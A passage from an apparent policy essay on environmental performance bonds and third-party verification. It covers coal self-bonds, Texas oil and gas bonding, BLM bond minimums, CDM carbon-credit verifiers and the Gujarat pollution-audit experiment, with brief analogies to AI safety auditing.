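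In Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'*, campaigners said the immediate threat from self-bonds had receded because sureties were fairly cheap and the companies still using self-bonds had good credit ratings. They wanted Congress to end the practice while it was easy to do so. Industry representatives denied that self-bonds put the public at risk. Federal rules still allowed self-bonds in July 2026, so a regulator could accept them before the next downturn.

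Replacing self-bonds with surety bonds moves the risk to the sureties, and IEEFA notes that GAO also questioned whether sureties had the financial strength to pay. A surety with many coal clients could face a lot of claims at once if the price of coal collapsed. Under the federal rules, a surety cannot cancel a bond during its term once a company has disturbed the land, but it can refuse to write new bonds. A miner in financial trouble may therefore keep its existing bonds but be unable to open the next section of its mine.

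Some states also offer bond pools, in which companies share the cost of coverage. According to GAO's *Surface Coal Mining*, a pool may combine bonds, taxes on coal production and other funds. Federal rules require a pool to have enough money to restore any land in default at any time, and to give each company a substantial economic incentive to comply.

Pools make bonds affordable for small companies, but they weaken each company's incentive to restore its land. Suppose that ten companies each owe $10 million of restoration and pay $2 million each into a pool. The pool can cover two failures, but a company that walks away saves $10 million and loses only its $2 million, with the others paying the rest. If a fall in coal prices ruins three companies in the same year, the pool is $10 million short. Pools suit accidents that strike one company at a time, but coal bankruptcies tend to come together.

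### The Texas bonding requirement

The best evidence on whether bonds change behavior comes from oil and gas. Before 2002, many Texas operators could drill without a bond, and a company that went bankrupt could leave its wells for the state to plug. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas extended its bond requirement to all operators. The legislature passed the law in June 2001, and from March 2002 each company had to provide a bond, letter of credit or cash deposit when it next renewed its annual license.

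The bond amounts were small. Texas Statutes (1991) set them at $25,000 for a company with up to 10 wells, $50,000 for one with 11 to 99, and $250,000 for one with 100 or more. A company with 99 wells therefore had to guarantee only about $505 per well.

The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, assigned companies their renewal months, so they could not choose when they came under the rule. In each month of the first year, Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one. He also checked operators in neighboring Louisiana, in case a national event had affected the whole industry.

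Many small companies left the industry. The figures below, from the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, show the estimated share of companies that left each year (March to February).

| Size of company by output | 2001 | 2002 (bond introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
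| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The requirement raised the overall exit rate by about 5 to 7 percentage points in its first year but had no measurable effect on the largest companies. The smallest 80% of companies also cut production by about 5% on average when they became bonded.

Environmental damage fell more than one might expect from such small bonds. Companies that left the industry before the requirement abandoned about 0.08 wells for each lease they operated, compared with about 0.025 for companies that left after it took full effect. The number of abandoned, or "orphan", wells that departing companies left behind dropped from roughly 16 a month to 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.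 The comparison with Louisiana puts the fall in blowouts at 51%.

These environmental estimates are less certain than those for exits, because they mostly compare Texas before and after the change. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mainly procedural. But he dates the fall in violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone needed a bond under it. Companies may have cleaned up their records in advance to get a better price on their bonds, or something else may have contributed.

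The averages do not show that the requirement may have led some companies to abandon wells sooner during the transition, before it reduced the number that later companies abandoned. In the year before March 2003, many small companies left without ever posting a bond. They abandoned about 0.09 wells per lease, much the same rate as small companies that had left earlier, but more of them were leaving.

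### How small bonds had a large effect

A company has almost no financial reason to spend tens of thousands of dollars plugging a well if its guarantee is only $505. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, explains that insurers set premiums according to a driller's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry, probably because sureties were selective about their clients.

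The sureties screened companies more closely than Boyd expected. He thought they would look mainly at bankruptcy risk. This suggests that a surety will consider a company's conduct if it can judge it easily. Sureties in Texas could do so, presumably because the state regulator had been recording violations for years. Private screening seems to have worked well there, but it probably relied on public inspection.

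Sureties can also withdraw for reasons unrelated to their clients. According to the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill to change the new requirement argued that many small producers had been unable to get bonds at a reasonable price since the attacks of September 11, 2001. If they were right, some of the exits in Boomhower's data came from a shortage of bonds rather than the companies' own risks. The comparison with Louisiana cannot show whether this happened, because operators there did not face the new Texas requirement.

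*Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* (2025) raised the same doubt in New Mexico. It questioned whether the surety and insurance markets could in practice supply the higher bonds that a group of applicants had proposed. A government that requires surety bonds gives private surety companies a say in who may operate, and those companies can change their minds at short notice.

### Bonds that cover a fraction of the cost

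Most American oil and gas bonds are far smaller than the cost of clean-up. The Bureau of Land Management, which regulates drilling on federal land, estimates that plugging a well and restoring the surface costs $35,000 to $200,000, with an average of $71,000, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). Until 2024, a company could cover all its wells on one federal lease with a $10,000 bond, or all its federal wells in a state with a $25,000 bond, both less than the lowest estimate for a single well.

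The largest operators had even less bond coverage per well, because a single nationwide bond could cover all their federal wells. According to 2024 bureau figures cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense, the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and provided $671 per well. A company would have had to spend about $71,000 cleaning up a well to recover that $671. GAO and the Interior Department's inspector general had repeatedly warned that the old minimums gave companies too little reason to clean up.

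In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bonds to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, and abolished nationwide bonds. Even $500,000 is only enough to clean up about seven wells at the average cost. The bureau gave companies with existing lease and statewide bonds time to comply, and later extended the statewide deadline by a year to June 22, 2027 (*BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*). The higher minimums have never applied in full, so their effect on abandoned wells is not yet known.

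They may never apply. In *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), a rule proposed on June 24, the Bureau of Land Management plans to return to $10,000 and $25,000 and asks whether it should also bring back nationwide bonds. Public comment closed on August 24, and no final rule appears to have followed by early October.

The bureau concedes that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to restore well sites. To compensate, it plans to review each bond at least every five years, and can then demand more money from risky operators. Officials could already raise individual bonds under the old minimums, yet nationwide bonds still averaged $671 per well. Tailoring bonds to each operator is sensible in principle, however, and the bureau tightened its review procedure in 2024. The campaigners at WELC (2026) also argue that the proposal would break the Mineral Leasing Act, which requires adequate bonding before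 drilling begins.

Case-by-case reviews also depend on officials being strict with companies in trouble, but *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes coal and gas regulators easing off on distressed companies, because enforcement might push them into liquidation and leave the public to pay for the clean-up. These companies keep unproductive wells and mines going to put off the clean-up. Demanding a larger bond once a company is already weak may cause the bankruptcy that the bond was supposed to insure against, so regulators have to collect the money early.

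Several states have similar gaps. In Texas, bonds covered only one-sixth of clean-up costs in 2015, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center (2021). The state still had the same bond amounts in 2023, when a bill in the legislature proposed raising the lowest from $25,000 to $40,000 and the highest from $250,000 to $400,000. By January 2026, more than 11,000 orphan wells were waiting for the state to plug them, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Boomhower found that bonding sharply reduced the number of wells companies abandoned as they left, but it did not end the problem.

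Unlike the federal government, New Mexico has raised its bond requirements. On September 28, 2026, its State Land Office put into effect the first increase in 40 years for companies leasing state trust land (KANW, *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements*, 2026). The minimum bond, previously $10,000 to $25,000, is now $150,000, and companies with a record of violations may have to post more. Industry groups say the office has no authority to impose the increase, and the office has asked a court to confirm that it does.

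Even the new minimum may be too low. A committee of the state legislature estimated in 2025 that plugging 1,400 identified wells could cost between $700 million and $1.6 billion, or roughly $500,000 to $1.1 million each, far above the federal average. Estimates are this uncertain even for a job that contractors do routinely, so regulators would find it much harder to set a bond for a harm that has never occurred.

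The public pays the clean-up costs that bonds don't cover. In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, Congress set aside $4.7 billion for orphan wells, including $250 million for those on federal land. At the average cost, the $250 million would plug about 3,500 wells. In Utah Public Radio's *Lower oil and gas bonds on federal land could cost taxpayers billions* (2026), a campaigner for the National Wildlife Federation says there are about 16,000 abandoned wells on public land, which would cost about $1.1 billion to plug.

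### Whether bonds unfairly exclude small companies

The main objection to larger bonds is that small companies cannot get them. The Bureau of Land Management gives this as a reason for its 2026 proposal. Sureties ask small operators for substantial collateral and high premiums, and many of these operators lack the credit to get a bond at a reasonable rate. A company that no surety will accept must deposit the full amount in cash. In Boomhower's data, the smallest fifth of Texas operators had annual revenues below about $26,600 in 2010 prices, so a $25,000 cash deposit could equal roughly a year's revenue.

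Some of the companies that leave may be sound. A surety charges for its paperwork and profit as well as for the expected loss, and a careful new company has no record to show the surety.

The reply is that many small companies were profitable only because they could avoid paying for their own damage. Suppose a company could earn $50,000 from a new well, before the $71,000 cost of plugging it. With a $671 bond, it can drill the well, abandon it and keep $49,329, while the public pays the remaining $70,329 of the plugging cost. Together, the company and the public are $21,000 worse off than if it had not drilled. A full bond would rightly stop this company from drilling.

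The Texas evidence mostly supports the reply. Boomhower found that most of the affected production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, and that there was less of the high-cost production whose harm may have outweighed its benefit. Good wells did not sit idle either. Among the smallest three-fifths of companies, 12.8% of high-quality leases changed hands in the year of the requirement, compared with 3.9% in the years around it. These are averages, so they cannot show that every company that left deserved to leave.

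They also come from a requirement that was modest by today's standards. A $150,000 minimum is six times what the smallest Texas companies had to provide, and it might exclude a much larger number of sound operators. Troy Shelley, a Republican state representative in Utah, told Utah Public Radio that $25,000 would not even get somebody out to plug a well, but that bonds could also be high enough to "ruin the industry". In June 2026, Utah announced a plan to bring bonds on state land into line with current costs, which industry and activist groups welcomed.

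Exempting small companies would create a different problem, because large companies could sell their worst wells to them. *Too Liable To Regulate* describes well-capitalized companies selling sites to buyers that cannot afford to clean them up. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes a company called Remnant, which acquired several hundred wells that larger companies had drilled decades earlier. Remnant arrived in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years.

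A company's size is a poor guide to whether it can pay for clean-up. A rule based only on size would class Diversified Energy, one of the companies in *Too Liable To Regulate*, as one of the safest operators in the country. It owned about 68,000 wells, more than the next five producers combined, and had a market value of $1.14 billion. Plugging those wells at $35,000 each, the bottom of the federal range, would cost about $2.4 billion, although the company would pay this over many years and its wells may be cheaper to plug than federal ones.

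## Carbon credits issued only after outside verification

Under American coal law, public inspectors decide when to release a bond, but the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, leaves much of the checking to private companies. A project in a developing country earns credits by reducing greenhouse gas emissions, and the developer receives them only after a private verifier certifies the reduction. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another gas, and industrialized countries can count it toward their own emissions targets.

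By September 2011, the Clean Development Mechanism had issued about 745 million credits and had almost 3,500 registered projects in 72 countries, according to the *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2011). The Executive Board is the UN body that runs the mechanism. Trade in the credits was worth about $20 billion in 2010, down from a peak of $33 billion in 2008.

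### From project design to credits

The process has seven steps, which the UN's climate secretariat lists in UNFCCC's *CDM Project Cycle*.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Project design | Developer | Describes the project, using an approved method for calculating reductions |
| National approval | Governments involved | Confirm that participation is voluntary; the host government also confirms that the project aids sustainable development |
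| Validation | Private verifier | Checks the design against the mechanism's rules |
| Registration | Executive Board | Formally accepts the project |
| Monitoring | Developer | Measures the project's emissions |
| Verification and certification | Private verifier | Checks the measurements and confirms the reduction in writing |
| Issue | Executive Board | Issues the credits |

Schneider and Mohr (2010) explain in *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)*, a report for the conservation group WWF, that the developer hires and pays the verifier for both validation and verification. After each step, UN staff check the verifier's submission, and the Board can examine it too. A full review follows only if a government or three Board members request one. Credits therefore require the private verifier's certificate, but the certificate does not guarantee that they will be issued.

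### A reward instead of a deposit

A carbon credit is a reward, whereas a performance bond puts the company's own money at risk. A carbon project's developer pays for the project and waits for the credits to sell, so it never has to give a government a deposit it may not get back.

Credits give a developer the same incentive to choose a real reduction over a sham as a deposit of equal value would, but a reward attracts more dishonest applicants. Suppose that the credits are worth $1 million and that 15% of shams get a certificate. With a $1 million deposit, a company that plans to cut nothing expects to lose $850,000, so it has good reason not to apply. With credits, it expects to gain $150,000, minus the cost of the paperwork, so it has reason to apply. The verifier then has to reject many applicants who would never have posted a deposit.

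Few people are in a position to notice a false certificate. A company that buys a worthless carbon credit has little reason to complain, because it can still use the credit to meet its target. By contrast, a landowner next to a badly restored mine can see the damage and object.

### How the Board supervised the verifiers

A verifier needs accreditation from the CDM Executive Board, which is similar to the licenses that some American lawmakers have proposed for AI verifiers. The Board can order a spot check, an unscheduled assessment of whether a verifier still meets the requirements, and then decide whether the verifier keeps its accreditation. Schneider and Mohr counted 11 spot checks by mid-2010. The Board suspended four verifiers between November 2008 and March 2010, including the three largest in the market.

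| Verifier | Suspended | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| DNV | November 2008 to February 2009 | Poor internal audits and little evidence that qualified experts had reviewed projects |
| SGS United Kingdom | September to December 2009 | Internal reviews that missed errors and little evidence of staff competence |
| TÜV SÜD | From March 2010 | Approval of projects it had doubts about and weak staff qualifications |
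| KEMCO | From March 2010, in some sectors | Problems including staff qualifications |

Most of these reasons concern careless or undocumented checking rather than certificates proven false. Inspectors who sampled DNV's projects could not find written evidence that the named experts had contributed, and one person who approved a verification was not qualified to do so (CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV*). The Board inspected SGS after noticing that information in one request conflicted with earlier ones, though it did not think the inconsistency had affected the number of credits issued (CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-Conformities and Identified Corrective Actions*).

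The TÜV SÜD case was more serious. The firm had approved some projects despite doubting that they needed the credits to go ahead. The CDM Executive Board said in *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* that this cast doubt on the firm's ability to give an opinion free of "undue pressure". It also considered three months' experience in a technical area too little to show that a staff member was competent.

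A suspended verifier could continue most work under existing contracts but could not submit new requests for registration or credits. TÜV SÜD had six months to fix the problems or lose its accreditation. An analyst quoted in Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* expected little immediate effect on prices, because credits from other verifiers in the UN's large backlog would replace TÜV SÜD's. Suspending a dominant firm for long would have been harder. DNV had validated nearly half of all registered projects, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009), and the Board reinstated it after less than three months.

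In 2010 the Board began scoring verifiers on the errors in their submissions, but it set a lenient standard. Each error counted for 1 to 5 points. The Board would demand corrective action from a verifier that averaged 0.5 points per registration request, and propose a spot check at an average of 3. Wrongly accepting that a project needed the credits counted for 5 points, so a verifier could make this mistake in 60% of its projects before it triggered a spot check, as Schneider and Mohr point out. They also found it astonishing that Bureau Veritas, which they rated worst, had not faced a spot check in the previous years.

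Verifiers also had little money at stake. The mechanism's rules allowed the Board to make them replace excess credits, but by mid-2010 it had never done so, despite serious breaches. A procedure for holding them liable for negligence or fraud was still a draft in 2012, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. A verifier could lose future business by approving a bad project, but also by rejecting one, since the developer could hire a more lenient competitor next time.

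### Public staff checked the work again

Because the verifiers performed poorly, the Board also had UN staff screen every request for registration or credits. Schneider and Mohr examined 915 projects that verifiers had approved and that reached a final decision between April 2008 and March 2010. The Board registered 36% automatically and another 57% after corrections, and rejected 7%.

This screening took a lot of work. In late 2010 the secretariat brought in 25 outside experts to clear a backlog. A year later it could no longer process projects within 30 days, and the Board was planning to replace individual checks with risk-based spot checks (CDM Watch's *Summary of CDM Executive Board Meeting 64* (2011)). Private verification had reduced the workload of public staff, but they were still needed to catch the verifiers' mistakes.

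### The hypothetical baseline

The hardest part of a verifier's job is establishing what would have happened without the project. The number of credits depends on the baseline, the amount of greenhouse gas that would have entered the atmosphere otherwise. A project must also be additional, meaning that it would not have gone ahead without income from the credits. If investors would have built a wind farm anyway, its credits don't represent any extra cut in emissions, even if its electricity output is measured accurately.

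Developers often tried to show additionality with an investment analysis. Suppose a hydroelectric plant costs $40 million and its investors want a return of at least 11% a year. If the plant will earn $5 million a year after running costs, the return is 12.5% and the investors would build it without credits. If the developer reports that it will earn $4 million, the calculated return is 10% and the project appears to need credits.

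Some developers seem to have done something similar. Schneider and Mohr describe Chinese hydropower projects whose analyses assumed that 20–25% less electricity would reach the grid than the plants generated. The Board found key figures poorly supported in about 60% of the projects it rejected, and it cited a failure to show additionality in about 80%. A good verifier can catch an unrealistic electricity estimate by comparing it with figures from other plants, but confirming that the investors would have declined to invest at 10% is much harder.

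In the year to October 2010, the Board rejected 47 of the 631 registration requests it finalized, but only 5 of 588 requests to issue credits for projects already registered, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2010). Those five accounted for about 0.2% of the credits requested. The difference is probably partly because a verifier can check a meter reading more easily than an investor's intentions. But the Board had also settled the question of additionality at registration, so the low rejection rate for credits does not mean that they were sound.

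### When the verifier follows a faulty standard

To improve an audit, it helps to distinguish two sources of over-crediting. A verifier may misreport the facts, or it may report them correctly under a standard that awards too many credits.

Let S be the baseline under the approved method and T the true one. Let A be the project's actual emissions and R the emissions the verifier certifies. The developer receives S − R credits for a real reduction of T − A, so the excess is

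(S − T) + (A − R).

Excess credits can come from a baseline that the standard sets too high or from misreported emissions. Suppose a factory would have emitted 50,000 tonnes without a project, but the standard's method sets the baseline at 100,000. With the project, the factory emits 40,000 tonnes, but the verifier certifies emissions of 30,000. The factory receives 70,000 credits for a real reduction of 10,000 tonnes. An honest verifier would certify 40,000 tonnes, reducing the credits to 60,000. That would still leave 50,000 excess credits, because the verifier has no power to change the baseline.

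In 2005 the Board allowed developers to ignore clean-technology subsidies introduced after 2001 when they calculated baselines and demonstrated additionality. The aim was sensible, because governments might otherwise have avoided subsidizing wind power for fear of losing credits. But a wind farm that the subsidy had already made profitable could still qualify, and a verifier that followed the rule had no reason to object. Schneider and Mohr thought this dilemma might be impossible to solve.

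The Board rejected 14 Chinese wind projects because their developers could not show that a cut in subsidized electricity prices had left the incentive to invest intact. It suspected that credits were replacing the subsidy. After developers complained that the decisions made the market unpredictable, the Board considered a general guideline but chose to judge such policies case by case. An independent verifier would also have had trouble predicting the Board's decisions.

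Credits for industrial gas projects could reward factories for producing more of the gas they were paid to destroy. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Factories earned credits for destroying it, and the CDM treated one tonne as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At an illustrative $10 per credit, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 would earn $117,000. A factory that produced three tonnes of it for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant would earn $3,510 in credits per tonne of refrigerant, before the cost of destroying the gas. The factory might then make unwanted refrigerant, or run its plant less efficiently, to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The rules limited how much each factory could claim, but a factory below its limit could still gain by producing more.

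A verifier could accurately measure every kilogram of gas entering the incinerator and still certify reductions from destroying gas that a factory had made to earn credits. The Board's methods panel questioned the environmental integrity of these projects, and by late 2011 the Board had studied the problem and begun revising the method. These steps confirm that the Board took the concern seriously, but they don't establish how much extra gas factories had made.

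Making verifiers more independent would reduce misreporting caused by commercial pressure. If someone other than the developer chose the verifier, for example by assigning one at random as researchers did with factory auditors in Gujarat, a firm like TÜV SÜD would have less reason to suppress its doubts. Independence also helps where the rules leave room for judgment, because a verifier paid by the developer may decide every unclear case in the developer's favor. But a verifier may also misreport because its staff lack the skills for the work, which is why Schneider and Mohr recommended courses and exams.

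To correct a faulty standard, Schneider and Mohr suggested replacing investment analyses with more objective tests, such as how common a technology already is in a country. By 2011 the Board had begun listing technologies that qualified automatically and introducing standard baselines for whole sectors. These tests leave verifiers less room to favor their clients, but if the Board sets one wrongly, every verifier repeats the mistake. Similarly, auditing compliance with a weak AI safety framework doesn't correct the framework's weaknesses.

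### How many credits were real

Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, write that more than 80% of issued carbon credits might not reflect real emission reductions, and that most of the projects researchers have examined closely greatly exaggerated their benefits. Researchers may have picked suspicious projects to examine, so the average could be somewhat better, but this is still a poor record for credits that auditors approved.

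Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), a longer study by the same two researchers, examined 95 projects that earlier work had found to be significantly overstated. All were registered with Verra, the largest registry in the voluntary market, where companies buy credits by choice. Among Verra's approved auditors still active in December 2024, 64% had validated at least one of the 95. A firm that has validated hundreds of projects could easily have one bad one among them, so this figure is not an error rate. It does suggest that removing a few rogue auditors would not solve the problem.

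Giles and Coglianese partly blame incentives. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and sellers, buyers and registries all gain when projects claim more credits, as Drilled, a climate news outlet, reported. But they also argue that no measurement can prove a project is additional, so auditors have to judge assumptions. A critic quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* replied that much of the market now uses credit ratings, which grade each project's risk on a sliding scale. Ratings can help buyers avoid the worst projects, but raters must also judge the same hypothetical baseline, and a low rating does not cancel a credit already issued.

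### Verification under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, which succeeds the CDM, still uses private verifiers. Its Supervisory Body accredits them to validate projects and certify reductions, according to UNFCCC's *Accreditation*. Until September 30, 2025, the body also let 28 CDM verifiers certify reductions from projects moving over from the CDM (UNFCCC).

The Supervisory Body approved the first credits on February 26, 2026, for a cookstove project in Myanmar that had transferred from the CDM. The Body had requested an updated method the year before (UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement*). Its chair, Mkhuthazi Steleki, told ESG News that updated values and more conservative calculations had produced about 40% fewer credits than older systems would have issued. He did not attribute the reduction to stricter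 verifiers.

This is only one project, and a lower number is not necessarily the right one. As a public check on the private certificate, the Supervisory Body also examined the request itself, and anyone affected by the project then had 14 days to appeal before the credits could be issued, according to Fastmarkets' *First issuances approved under PACM from Myanmar cookstove project with LoA*.

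## Factory pollution audits in Gujarat

Factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat depended for future work on the factories that hired them, just as carbon verifiers depend on developers. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in which someone other than the factory chose and paid the auditor. They knew of no earlier reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

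### Auditors hired by the factories

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court concluded that inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits and ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the results to the plant and the regulator.

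The court required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and to renew their certification with the regulator every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The court also let the regulator decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. If a plant filed no report, the regulator could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

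Under the old system, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, at 50 rupees to the dollar. Plants that stayed under this system during the experiment paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. At these prices, auditors were probably skipping measurements and inventing results.

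The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners then sued to abolish the audits, partly because the regulator did not follow up on them, but they lost.

The same conflict of interest may affect credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

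### What the researchers changed

The researchers worked with the regulator to study all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that required this kind of audit, most of which were textile factories. A random draw assigned 233 plants to a treatment group, and the other 240 stayed under the old system as a control group. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010, and treatment plants faced three changes from the start.

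The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor that it had to use, so a plant could no longer replace an auditor whose findings it disliked. They drew the auditors from certified firms that had volunteered, and more firms volunteered than the scheme needed.

They also paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee was $900 per plant whatever the auditor found, which covered the measurements at an average plant and left a small profit.

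Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, testing for the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors knew the probability of these "backchecks" but not when they would happen. The colleges did not compete with the auditors for work, because the rules allowed them to audit only a more polluting class of plant.

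In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated

δ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings.

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the readings typically vary, puts different pollutants on one scale. For sulfur dioxide, the standard deviation was 108 parts per million, so an auditor whose readings were 54 parts per million too low would score −0.5. The researchers averaged the scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. Readings that were too high could offset others that were too low, so the formula penalized consistent bias more than random error.

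The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average fee therefore stayed at $900.

### How the auditors' reports changed

Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced repeat readings at a sample of control plants. The table compares the auditors' readings with these. "Dust" means fine particles in chimney gases. The legal limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

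| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Dust just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust just below the limit, according to repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in repeat tests. The auditors' dust readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests deliberate falsification. If plants had been aiming for that range to save money on pollution control, the repeat readings would have clustered there too, but 59% of them were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings.

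The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the changes removed about 70% of that bias.

Some audit firms, 15 of them in the second year, worked in both groups at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a control plant, so the results do not simply reflect more honest firms joining the scheme.

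The figures also give a rough estimate of q, the probability that an auditor certifies a violator. Under the old system, 44% of the repeat readings were over the limit, and auditors wrongly passed 29% of all readings, or about 65% of the violations. Under the new system, 38% were over the limit, and auditors wrongly passed about 5% of all readings, or 14% of the violations.

If auditors never failed a compliant plant, a deposit securing $100,000 of pollution control would have to be at least $286,000 with the old auditors and $116,000 with the new ones. These figures are only illustrative, because they treat every reading as a separate certificate and ignore the natural variation in pollution between visits. But they suggest that changing who hires and checks the auditor could allow a much smaller deposit, which would tie up less of the company's money and give less reason for bribery.

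### Emissions fell at the dirtiest plants

From April to July 2011, about six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. To estimate the effect of the audits, they excluded plants that had also received extra inspections in a separate experiment. Among the rest, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group.

Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, though this estimate is imprecise. The fall in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. The overall result depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimated overall reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were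 also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The reductions came mostly from plants far above the limit, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above the limit but less than 1.5 times as high, and in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit.

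A deposit that depended on a single pass-or-fail decision would have rewarded almost none of this improvement, because a plant that cuts its pollution from twelve times the limit to six times still fails. The sliding scale that Kuusela prefers for logging would return part of the plant's deposit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the changes at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions about the damage from pollution and leave out some of the cost of reducing it.

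### Which changes mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, because every treatment plant got all three. The researchers combined them because there were too few plants to test each change separately, and because they expected the changes to reinforce one another. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with occasional repeat readings.

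Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visiting a plant and taking readings cost an auditor about $520 more than inventing them. The new fee was only about $420 higher than the old average, so an auditor interested only in money would have kept the increase and continued to invent results. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2003 study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

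The evidence for accuracy pay is slightly better because the bonuses began a year later. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. Nothing similar happened in the control group. But this comparison was not randomized, so something else may have changed at the start of that year.

The highest and lowest fees also differed by only $350, less than the estimated cost of doing the work. Auditors may have worried more about losing their certificates or their place in the scheme. During the first year, they knew the researchers were checking their accuracy, but the scheme set no specific penalty for poor work.

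Fear of detection may make auditors report more accurately even without the other changes, though the researchers call the evidence for this tentative. When the colleges began repeating readings at control plants, which still chose and paid their auditors, audit firms whose clients had recently had a repeat visit reported more accurately at other control plants.

### Conditions that made the experiment possible

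Pollution concentrations are well suited to repeat testing because a second team can measure the same outlet with the same equipment a few days later, at modest cost. A single mismatch proves little, since a factory's emissions vary from day to day, but an auditor whose readings are consistently lower than the repeat readings is probably biased. This method would be much less useful for an obligation that an auditor can examine only once.

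Plants knew the date of each audit in advance, so they could turn on pollution control equipment or run their boilers less that day. An honest auditor would then record an unusually low reading. This may explain some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the unannounced repeat readings, but it would not explain why so many reports fell just below the limit.

Roughly 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a typical year. Some had closed or claimed an exemption, while others accepted the risk of a penalty. The researchers suspected that under the old system, especially dirty plants avoided filing. A plant that had posted a deposit could not escape a penalty by failing to file.

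The regulator could also impose serious penalties. In the year before the experiment, it had issued violation notices to about a quarter of the plants that later submitted audits and cut off electricity or other utilities at about 10%. Only about 3% had posted a bank guarantee for their future environmental performance. The experiment therefore tested more honest auditing under a regulator that already had strong powers, and it provides no direct evidence on whether deposits could replace those powers.

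It is also unclear exactly why the plants cleaned up. Duflo and colleagues infer that the plants expected the regulator to act on more reliable reports, but the penalties in the study's data followed the regulator's own inspections. The repeat visits may have made some owners feel more closely watched by the authorities. The two-year experiment also does not show whether the effects would last, and the researchers warn that the teams repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

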